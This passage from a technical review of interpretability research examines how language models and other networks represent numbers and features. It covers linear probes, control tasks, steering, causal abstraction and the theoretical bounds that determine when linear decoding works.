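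Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral's hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with larger answers. At the best layers, the model then gave a larger answer 73 per cent of the time, so the direction affects the output. But the test counted any increase as a success, so the result doesn't show that the model reads an exact value from that direction.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered the exact values of numbers from the embeddings of most of the models they tested. Their probe applies a linear map to the embedding, compares the result with a vector for each number from 0 to 999, and picks the number with the highest score. It builds these vectors from sines and cosines, so it can identify numbers that were not in its training data. Its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was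 zero.

They take this result to contradict the claim that language models encode numbers linearly. But their probe is also linear until it picks the highest score, so the exact value is linearly decodable in the sense defined at the start. The failure of regression shows only that no single direction encodes the value precisely enough. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings had little wave structure and on which the probe was inaccurate. That model still got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, so a language model can add accurately without embeddings that suit this probe.

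The sinusoidal features persist in later layers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used similar probes on numbers in ordinary sentences, in six models. Accuracy on held-out numbers was above 90 per cent in most cases, and the weak results came mostly from the first and last layers. If the linear head caused this structure, it should be easiest to find in the last layer, but these probes are a poor test of that because they read the hidden state at the number itself, where the head has to predict the next token and doesn't need the number's value.

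### How models add with these features

Removing Fourier features harms addition in a language model, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' small transformer. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7 per cent accuracy. They then filtered the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks to remove the components that the output matrix would turn into waves of certain frequencies across the number tokens. Low frequencies were those with periods longer than about 10. The table gives the model's accuracy after filtering, in per cent.

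| Filtered blocks | Without low frequencies | Without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The MLP blocks mostly supplied the low frequencies, which give the approximate size of the answer, and attention supplied most of the high frequencies, which determine the last digit. Consistent with this, when low frequencies were removed from the MLP blocks, answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing high frequencies from attention led to errors of less than 6.

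Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine size and waves in one formula. They model the hidden state for a number a as a fixed matrix times the vector

(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry is a line and the others are circles, so the numbers lie on a kind of helix. To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on a different sum and replaced the hidden state of one input number with the one the formula gives for the right number. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. Patching in the real hidden state raised it by 8.34, and using only its top nine principal components raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't the model's whole representation of numbers.

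In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and the later blocks turn it into logits. This resembles the clock algorithm for modular addition, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. The evidence was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also add in other ways.

They suggest that circles make addition more robust than a line alone would. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 explained 99.7 per cent of the variation along it. Yet for sums below 100, adding two positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J scored above 80 per cent. Over 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too high or too low. An error of 10 leaves the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, so only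 the slower wave and the line can prevent it.

### What these results imply about heads

The four architectures trained on web text in *Convergent Evolution* all have a linear head that shares its matrix W with the input embeddings, so the probed embeddings are also the rows of W. The last digit was decodable in the transformer but not in the LSTM, so a linear head with a shared matrix does not guarantee that the last digit is decodable. A model can give the token 17 the highest score in the right contexts without placing its embedding near those of 7 and 27.

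In a second comparison, with the same type of linear output head, Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on addition from random weights. The resulting model had no high-frequency peaks in its embeddings or block outputs, yet it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. So a model with a linear head can do addition mostly correctly without these features, although the pretrained model that had them was more accurate.

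Pretrained embeddings can make addition much easier to learn. The smaller GPT-2 scored 54 per cent when trained from random weights, but 100 per cent with frozen pretrained embeddings and random weights elsewhere. In the standard GPT-2 design, the output head shares the embedding matrix. If these models kept that design, the experiment also gave them a pretrained head, and the improvement could have come from the input embeddings, the head or both.

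A shared matrix might also help explain the decodable digits in nine-digit addition, because the head's weights are then the embeddings. Training the same model with separate matrices would test this. Fourier features don't generally require sharing, since GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices, all have separate matrices. But none of these language models has a multilayer head, so we can't tell from their number representations what would happen without a linear head.

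## What linear probes show and what they miss

In the division experiment, linear probes recovered the answer beneath a multilayer head in some runs but not in others. In language models, linear probes recovered the last digit from a transformer's number embeddings but not from an LSTM's. How much these results reveal about a network depends on how researchers train the probe, which labels they choose and what they compare the score with.

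### Probing step by step

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the method to neuroscience, where researchers trained classifiers to predict what people were seeing from their brain activity. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016. A typical study has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that the probe cannot change it.
2. Run the network on labelled inputs and record the hidden state at one layer for each input.
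3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the hidden states, usually with a penalty on large weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on inputs left out of the fitting.
5. Compare that accuracy with a baseline, such as the same probe on the raw inputs or on an untrained copy of the network.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate probe to each of many layers in image classifiers. At layer k, the probe computes

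softmax(Wh_k + b),

which is the same form as a linear head. Fitting it with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, although researchers can still stop training it too early.

Alain and Bengio probed several networks, including ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw image was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error was 94 per cent after the first block, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last. They attribute this fall to the linear output layer. In their view, the loss pushes the last hidden states to be linearly separable, and earlier layers become more separable as a by-product. But all their networks had a linear output layer, so the experiments can't show whether the pattern depends on it.

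Their results also show why probes need an untrained network as a baseline. On handwritten digits, the probe's error was 8 per cent on the pixels and 2 per cent on the layers of a network with random weights. A probe accuracy of 98 per cent on a trained network would therefore not show that training had taught it anything about digits.

Probes can reveal faults that the final accuracy does not. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers and a connection that bypassed the first half. This connection made the network trainable, but the probes detected no useful signal passing through the bypassed layers.

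### Random labels as a control

The main danger of a powerful probe is that it may be doing the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". A strong enough classifier could recognise objects from activity in the retina, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects. Similarly, if every input produces a different hidden state at each layer, a large enough nonlinear probe can recover from any layer anything that the input determines.

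Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. The label stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe that has memorised it can also get it right in new sentences. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help. They define

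selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP gained only 0.1 points on the real task, and it memorised so well that this gain is no evidence of nonlinearly encoded grammar. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, so linear probes need a control too. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real labels.

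Selectivity depends on the hidden state as well as the probe. When the linear probe used ELMo's second layer instead of its first, its accuracy on parts of speech was slightly lower, at 96.6 per cent, but its accuracy on random labels fell to 65.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on random labels does not come from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should do equally well on any representation. The paper's own probe got 74.48 per cent of random labels right, although other tests in the paper had suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

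A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

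### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information I(T; R), the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a property T. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

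I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property without the hidden state, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new data. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a hidden state that encodes the answer.

The argument is valid, but it leads to an awkward conclusion, which Pimentel and colleagues accept. If BERT gives every sentence different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so measuring that information can't show what BERT has learned.

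One study measured how much BERT's hidden states add to knowing the word alone. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for the word-only control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12 per cent.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, which settles part of Pimentel and colleagues' dispute with Hewitt and Liang. The remaining disagreement is about the goal of probing. A linear probe makes sense for someone who wants to know what a linear head could extract, even if an MLP would extract more. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

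### Information that a particular readout can use

Xu and colleagues supply one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define the usable information about Y in X as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The last term is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X.

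In the earlier example, the task is to tell whether two signs a and b agree, and all four combinations are equally likely. If V contains only linear classifiers, the pair (a, b) provides no usable information about agreement, because the best such classifier gives each answer a probability of one half. The triple (a, b, ab) provides one bit. If V also contains two-layer networks, the pair and the triple each provide one bit. An encoder can therefore increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decrypting a text as an example, and notes that usable information equals mutual information when V contains every function.

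The choice of V should depend on what receives the hidden state. Many neuroscientists use only linear probes because they consider linear maps the most faithful model of how one brain region uses another's output. Ivanova and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation for many purposes, but point out that dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, often compute nonlinearly, and so do most steps between layers in language models.

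In an artificial network, a linear probe is a good model of the weighted sum that one neuron in the next layer computes before its nonlinearity. It is a poor model of the whole layer, since two ReLU neurons are enough to compute whether two features a and b are equal, which a linear probe on a and b cannot do. The natural choice of V, the set of allowed decoders, is the set of linear classifiers for a linear head and the set of two-layer networks of the same width for a two-layer head.

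### OthelloGPT and the wrong label

A linear probe can also fail because it is trained to find the wrong property, as happened with the Othello network OthelloGPT. Researchers first probed its hidden states for the colours of the stones. Nonlinear probes recovered the colours but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Linear probes later succeeded when they classified stones as "mine" or "yours" instead of by colour. A stone's colour is the product of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, which a small MLP can compute but a linear probe can't. The nonlinear probes therefore showed that the hidden states contained both pieces of information, but not that the network had computed the colours.

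Even the 62 to 75 per cent accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for linear probes of colour may not reflect any information about colour. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Othello starts with four stones on 64 squares and each move adds one, so about 46 per cent of squares are empty on average over a 60-move game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every stone would score about 73 per cent.

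The result also depends on the choice of positions. If researchers used only positions with Black to move, "mine" and "black" would be the same label, and a linear probe would recover both equally well.

Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing between sets of labels by fitting the map in the other direction, from the labels to the hidden state. The set that explains more of the hidden state's variance is probably closer to the network's own representation. This can favour one set over another, but it can't rule out a better set that nobody has tried.

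### Decoding a feature and steering with it

A probe with the right label and a good control still doesn't show that the network uses the property. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims:

- **Weak decodability:** a linear probe predicts the feature on new inputs of the kind it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe remains accurate when researchers alter the input in a way that changes the feature.
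- **Steerability:** moving the hidden state along the probe's direction changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

To test steerability for a probe with weights w, they replace the hidden state h with

h + (Δ/|w|²) w,

which raises the probe's reading by exactly Δ.

Researchers trained a linear probe to predict task progress from the activations of π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They measured progress as the fraction of the task's time remaining. On the first layer of the language model, the probe explained 95 per cent of the variance in progress. But its predictions hardly changed when the researchers altered the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, so it had apparently learned to predict progress from the images alone.

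Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained another probe, at layer 10, on data that included altered instructions labelled "no progress". This probe did respond to the instruction, although it explained only 33 per cent of the variance. They count this as strong decodability, but their own definition requires a probe to handle altered inputs without retraining. The new probe may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

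The researchers tried to steer the robot by shifting the first layer's hidden states to indicate 20 per cent more progress. Probes at later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not come closer to those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but the experiment shows only that steering failed at this layer along the direction of the probe that ignored the instruction. Another layer might work, as might another direction, since the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the one along which the network writes it.

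A feature can be useful without being steerable. The same kind of probe detected when a robot had stopped making progress, and it was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures.

### Function vectors that the unembedding cannot decode

Conversely, a direction can steer a model even when a linear readout does not recover the answer from its hidden states. One example is a function vector, which is the average hidden state after prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average after prompts without them. Adding this vector to the hidden state for a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

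Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with function vectors to the logit lens on 12 tasks in six language models. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. A method counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 per cent. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering succeeded in ten, and only the logit lens succeeded in three.

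One of the largest differences was for naming capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering reached 88.0 per cent, but the lens ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6 per cent of countries at any layer.

Unsurprisingly, the function vector itself doesn't decode to a capital, since the same vector works for France and Italy and can't contain both answers. Adding a vector v to the last hidden state would change the logits by Wv, which is the same for every country. The function vector must therefore change what later nonlinear layers compute. This fits Nadaf's finding that vectors for this task work best in early layers.

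The size of the gap is less convincing, because the two methods were scored differently. The lens counted as correct if it found the first token of the answer in unsteered hidden states, while steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered hidden states, its best result for capitals in this model was still only 7.8 per cent.

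At the last layer, however, the lens is the model's own output head, so a model about to write the expected first token must score it highly there. If these measurements included the last layer, as those without steering appear to have done, most of the successful outputs must have begun with a different token. The result would then reflect a difference in scoring and would not be evidence that the answer was hidden from a linear head.

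Nadaf also trained two-layer MLP probes, with random labels as a control. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations where only steering had succeeded. For the first letter of a word in one version of Gemma 2, the right answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for random labels.

He concludes that the models encoded this information nonlinearly. But he tried only two other decoders, the lens and a version of it that rescales and shifts each coordinate. An ordinary linear probe is much more flexible than either and might have recovered the same answers.

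The control was useful for another task, naming the colour of an object. The MLP probes appeared to succeed, scoring 82 to 88 per cent, but they scored 88 to 99 per cent on random labels because there are so few common colours that ten guesses usually include the right one.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions are often better than decoding for testing whether a network uses information, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same problem with capacity. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

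Suppose the task is to decide whether the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ have the same truth value. One possible algorithm computes the truth value of each statement and then compares them. To test whether a network stores the first truth value at some layer, researchers copy the part of the hidden state thought to contain it from one input to another. The output should then match the result of comparing the copied truth value with the second input's truth value for x₃ = x₄.

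The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers apply an invertible alignment map φ to the hidden state h. They replace some coordinates of φ(h) with those from another input, apply φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. They train φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In most studies φ is linear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each input has its own hidden state at every layer and that every layer has hidden states leading to each possible output. φ can then work like a lookup table. It puts the algorithm's variable in the chosen coordinates for every input, and its inverse sends each transplanted combination to a hidden state that produces the output the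 algorithm would give.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. In a small MLP with random weights, over 80 per cent of interventions using a nonlinear map gave the predicted output. The researchers also tested language models on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave almost perfect results even before training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

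Linear maps did not fit the untrained language model in this way. They became more successful during training, roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes the linear results look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes did better than the network, so they too can contribute part of the solution.

Restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks represent variables linearly. If a linear map fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may store the variable nonlinearly. In the trained MLP, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at all three. Either the third layer still encoded the equalities nonlinearly, or the nonlinear map was computing them. Without an assumption about how the network stores variables, the scores are consistent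 with both explanations.

Testing on new kinds of input partly addresses this problem. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names it hadn't been trained on, it no longer worked well. It had learned to handle particular names, whereas the algorithm treats all names alike. A map that passed such a test would be stronger evidence, whether or not it was linear.

### What a probe's result means under each head

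The table applies to a well-trained linear probe on h, the hidden state directly beneath the head of an accurate network.

| Result | Linear head | Multilayer head |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the network's answer | Expected, because the head does the same | The encoder has separated the answers, although the head didn't require it |
| Fails to recover the answer | Points to a fault in the probe or its data | The head may compute the answer from h |
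| Recovers another property | The network may not use it | The network may not use it |
| Fails to recover another property | The output may still determine it, as with agreeing signs on the square | The head may also compute and use it |

An intermediate layer always has nonlinear layers above it, so the right-hand column also applies to probes of that layer, even when the network's final head is linear.

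Testing whether a linear head uses a probe's direction u is simple. Moving h by αu changes the logits by αWu, whatever the input. If all entries of Wu are equal, the probabilities stay the same, so the head doesn't use u. With a multilayer head, the same movement can change the output for one input and not for another, so researchers have to test it on many inputs.

When neural collapse has arranged 113 answers in a simplex, a linear probe that separates even answers from odd ones has zero selectivity, because a random half of the answers is just as easy to separate from the rest. As a further control, researchers could fit the probe to 100 of the answers and test it on the other 13.

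With a penalty on large weights, the probe's weights are a combination of the 100 class means it was fitted to. Each of the 13 remaining means has the same dot product, −1/112, with all of those 100, so the probe gives all 13 answers the same score and cannot separate even answers from odd ones. If the answers lay on a few circles instead, the probe could still decode a property that depends on position on one circle, such as which half an answer is on, for answers left out of the fitting.

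## Nonlinear representations in trained networks, and why linear ones are common

A linear probe can fail because it has the wrong label or too little training, so its failure alone doesn't show that a representation is nonlinear. In a few networks, however, researchers have worked out how the hidden state stores a feature that has no single direction, and tested their explanation by intervention. These cases are evidence against different claims, because a feature without a single direction can still be linearly decodable.

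### A sequence stored by order of magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks called gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Each GRU received the whole sequence before it began to output the symbols in order, with each output becoming the next input. At the end of the input phase, all its information about the sequence was in its hidden state. GRUs with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of new sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones repeated almost all of them.

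The researchers first tested whether each position has its own subspace. They searched for a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. If so, copying a position's coordinates from another sequence should make the GRU output that sequence's symbol at that position. They then tried the same method with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

Neither version worked in the smallest networks. In a GRU with 64 units, however, the gates that control how much of each new input enters the hidden state closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on. Later symbols therefore entered with smaller weights, which suggested the form

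h ≈ Σ_j s_j e(x_j).

Here e(x) is a vector for symbol x, the same at every position, and the scale s_j shrinks roughly exponentially with the position j. (In the full version each coordinate has its own scale.) If this is right, adding s_j (e(x′) − e(x)) should change the symbol at position j from x to x′. The table shows how often, in per cent, each intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
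|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The position test is harder than the other two because it changes about half the positions at once. The others change one symbol at a time, but even on those tests the gap in the small networks is very large. Success with scaled vectors would not be enough evidence by itself, since that intervention also works in large GRUs that have a separate subspace for each position.

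For example, let each symbol be −1 or 1, and let h = x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4. The sign of h always gives x₁, because the other two terms add up to at most 3/4 in magnitude. But as h goes from its highest value to its lowest, x₂ is 1 for two values, −1 for the next two, and then repeats that pattern, so the best threshold on h gets only six of the eight right. Subtracting x₁ from h solves the problem, because the sign of what remains is x₂. Similarly, the GRU's linear head picks out the largest term, the output goes back in as an input, and the next step removes that term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

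The later symbols are a counterexample to the claim that features are linearly decodable, as well as to the claim that they are one-dimensional directions. With 64 units, a linear probe and an MLP probe both failed when they had to output the whole sequence at once, but probes that received their own previous answers succeeded. A large enough MLP could do the peeling, so the MLP's failure shows only that this one did not learn to.

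The code is linear in another sense, because each symbol at each position adds an approximately fixed vector. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation, and the successful intervention depends on it. But the code lacks linear accessibility, as does the earlier example h = z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks learn this code to save space, because it needs only 30 symbol directions, while separate directions for each position would require up to 30 × 9 = 270. Limited space doesn't fully explain the result, because in one of their controls, GRUs of the same small sizes learned linear subspaces when they did not receive their previous outputs. The feedback evidently matters, since it lets the network unpack one symbol at a time. Both versions have a linear head, but at the end of the reading phase, many nonlinear steps still separate the hidden state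 from most of the outputs.

The code suits memorising a list in order but would be a poor way to look up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues expect it could also arise in transformers but did not test this.

### Days and months on circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports circular representations that the researchers found without choosing concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of vectors and rebuild each hidden state from a few of them. An autoencoder needs many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions to cover a circle, so the researchers grouped similar vectors and examined each group. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

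They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, but the coordinates of a point on a circle do not, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero.

The causal test used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the hidden state at the starting day to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, so a model can have a circle without being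 able to calculate with it.

This is consistent with linear decodability. Seven points around a circle are the corners of a convex polygon, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, and a linear head can classify all seven days correctly. A linear test confined to that plane can also pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday together. It can pick out 44 of the 128 possible subsets of days. The circle is evidence only against the narrower claim that every feature is a single direction.

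The representation of the days may not be a continuous circle. The researchers had noticed that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's hidden state towards the previous or next day, and took this as evidence that the angle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days' average hidden states at an early layer and moved the hidden state along it at constant speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. It was least sensitive to small changes in the hidden state at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like spokes.

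Clock times shifted the hidden states along the curve in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. When the model continued "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's hidden state along the curve had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. So the model appears to store the time of day mostly along a separate direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the days.

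Gupta and colleagues also found that hidden states from ordinary web text clustered at the seven days, with none in between. A circular plot can therefore come from seven separate classes in a regular arrangement. This finding does not undermine the earlier interventions, which replaced one day with another.

### One feature on another's axis

Linear decoding fails more clearly in a small text classifier set in 2026 as a puzzle for students of interpretability. The classifier has a multilayer network on top of a sentence encoder, and it detects eight properties of a text, including whether the text mentions food or a country. At the second hidden layer, linear probes ranked texts almost perfectly for seven of the properties. For countries, the linear probe scored 0.487, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a small MLP probe scored 0.987.

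The network represents countries and food on the same axis. The side of zero a text falls on shows whether it mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country, with texts that mention countries close to zero. The squared position on this axis alone scored 0.976 for countries. The two labels were statistically independent in the data, so the network was not exploiting a correlation between them.

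This is the earlier example h = am in a working network. The sign a is linearly decodable, but the size m is not. Two ReLU neurons can recover m, the distance from zero, so later layers can easily turn it into a direction. They have to do this by the last hidden state, because each of the eight outputs is a linear score of that state.

A puzzle can't show how often ordinary training produces such codes, but one solver showed that training can be made to produce them. The solver added a penalty that trained the encoder to make a linear probe for countries fail. The linear probe's score fell to 0.519, while an MLP probe still scored 0.974 and the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent. The experiment does not explain why linear probes succeed so often on networks trained without such a penalty.

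### Linear maps inside the network

One explanation for why linear representations are common extends the argument about the output head to every layer. In a transformer, attention computes its queries, keys and values as W_Q h, W_K h and W_V h, and an MLP block begins with W₁h + b₁ (Barez et al.), so each neuron in that block starts from a weighted sum of the hidden state. One neuron can respond immediately to a feature that has its own direction, but the network needs at least one more nonlinear step if the feature is encoded as a distance from zero or as whether two signs agree.

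That makes linear access easy, but not necessary. An MLP block as a whole can compute whether a and b agree from the pair (a, b), just as a two-layer head can. Attention can do something similar across positions. The attention score for two positions is the dot product of a query and a key. If one position holds a and the other holds b, linear maps can extract the two numbers, and the dot product can then multiply them to give ab.

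The small GRUs are a counterexample to any stronger claim. They stored sequences in a form that linear probes could not decode, even though their gates also take weighted sums of the hidden state and their output head is linear.

Normalisation in transformers may discourage codes based on size, because it rescales the hidden state before each block and so removes the length of the whole vector. But the size of one component relative to the others survives, which is enough for an arrangement like the one for food and countries. Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend to use information they can retrieve with little computation as still largely speculative.

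### How much room linear decoding needs

Nonlinear decoding would be an advantage if networks were short of neurons. Garg and colleagues proved that representing m features, with at most k active at once, takes close to k² log m neurons if the features are decoded linearly, compared with about k log(m/k) if they are decoded nonlinearly.

The linear construction is simple. Give every feature a random vector a_i with d entries, each 1/√d or −1/√d, and use the same vector as its probe. The probe reads its own feature at full strength, and each other active feature disturbs the reading by the dot product of two random vectors. If every such product is smaller than ε/k, then k active features disturb a reading by less than ε. Following the constants in the proof, slightly more than

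(4k²/ε²) ln m

neurons are enough for such a set of vectors to exist.

For a million yes-or-no features, with four active at a time, the formula gives about 3,540 neurons at ε = 1/2, which is accurate enough to tell yes from no. Many language models are at least that wide. Doubling the number of features to two million adds fewer than 200 neurons. With a million features and eight active at a time, the total rises to about 14,150.

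The lower bound shows that the k² is unavoidable for any choice of vectors. The proof uses an m × m table of every probe's response to every feature. The table's diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A table with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank, so if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interfere. A theorem about graphs then guarantees that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so switching on those k features together makes the probe's error exceed ε.

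Nonlinear decoding avoids this bound by using more computation. The classical method is to choose, from all the sets of feature values that could have produced h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A single layer cannot generally solve this optimisation problem. Adding a bias and an activation function to each linear probe is not enough to avoid the bound.

Capacity therefore doesn't explain why linear decoding is common. A network has enough capacity for linear decoding when few features are active at once, and nonlinear decoding saves more capacity as more features become active.

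The bounds also allow many geometries, because accurate probes don't require the features' own vectors to be perpendicular. In an extreme example, Garg and colleagues add one common vector to every a_i and a different common vector to every probe b_i. With suitable lengths, the cosine between any two features' vectors is about 0.9, while the cosine between a feature's vector and its own probe is about 0.1. Linear decoding still works, so if networks have perpendicular feature directions, something other than the need for linear decoding must produce them.

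### Generalising to new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, propose that pressure. A model that has seen many cats on people and few people on cats should still recognise both parts of an unusual picture. They describe each input by k concepts that can vary freely, fix the encoder, and train a linear readout for each concept on only some of the combinations. They then impose three conditions:

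- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the hidden space gets the right label for all k concepts.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted training set is correct on all combinations.
- Stability: readouts from different permitted training sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers concepts with two values and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. The permitted training sets are either all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, or all those with k + 1 combinations in which one is an anchor and each of the others differs from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, these are 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations. If the three conditions hold, the hidden state for a combination c must be

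z_c = u_{1,c₁} + u_{2,c₂} + … + u_{k,c_k},

and the change from one value of a concept to the other, u_{i,1} − u_{i,0}, must be perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept. The converse is also true.

### The case of two concepts

With two concepts, both rules permit the same training sets, namely any three of the four combinations. If the concepts are colour and shape, the four hidden states are RD (red disc), BD (blue disc), RS (red square) and BS (blue square). When a linear readout can separate the data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary bisects the shortest line between the two classes at a right angle.

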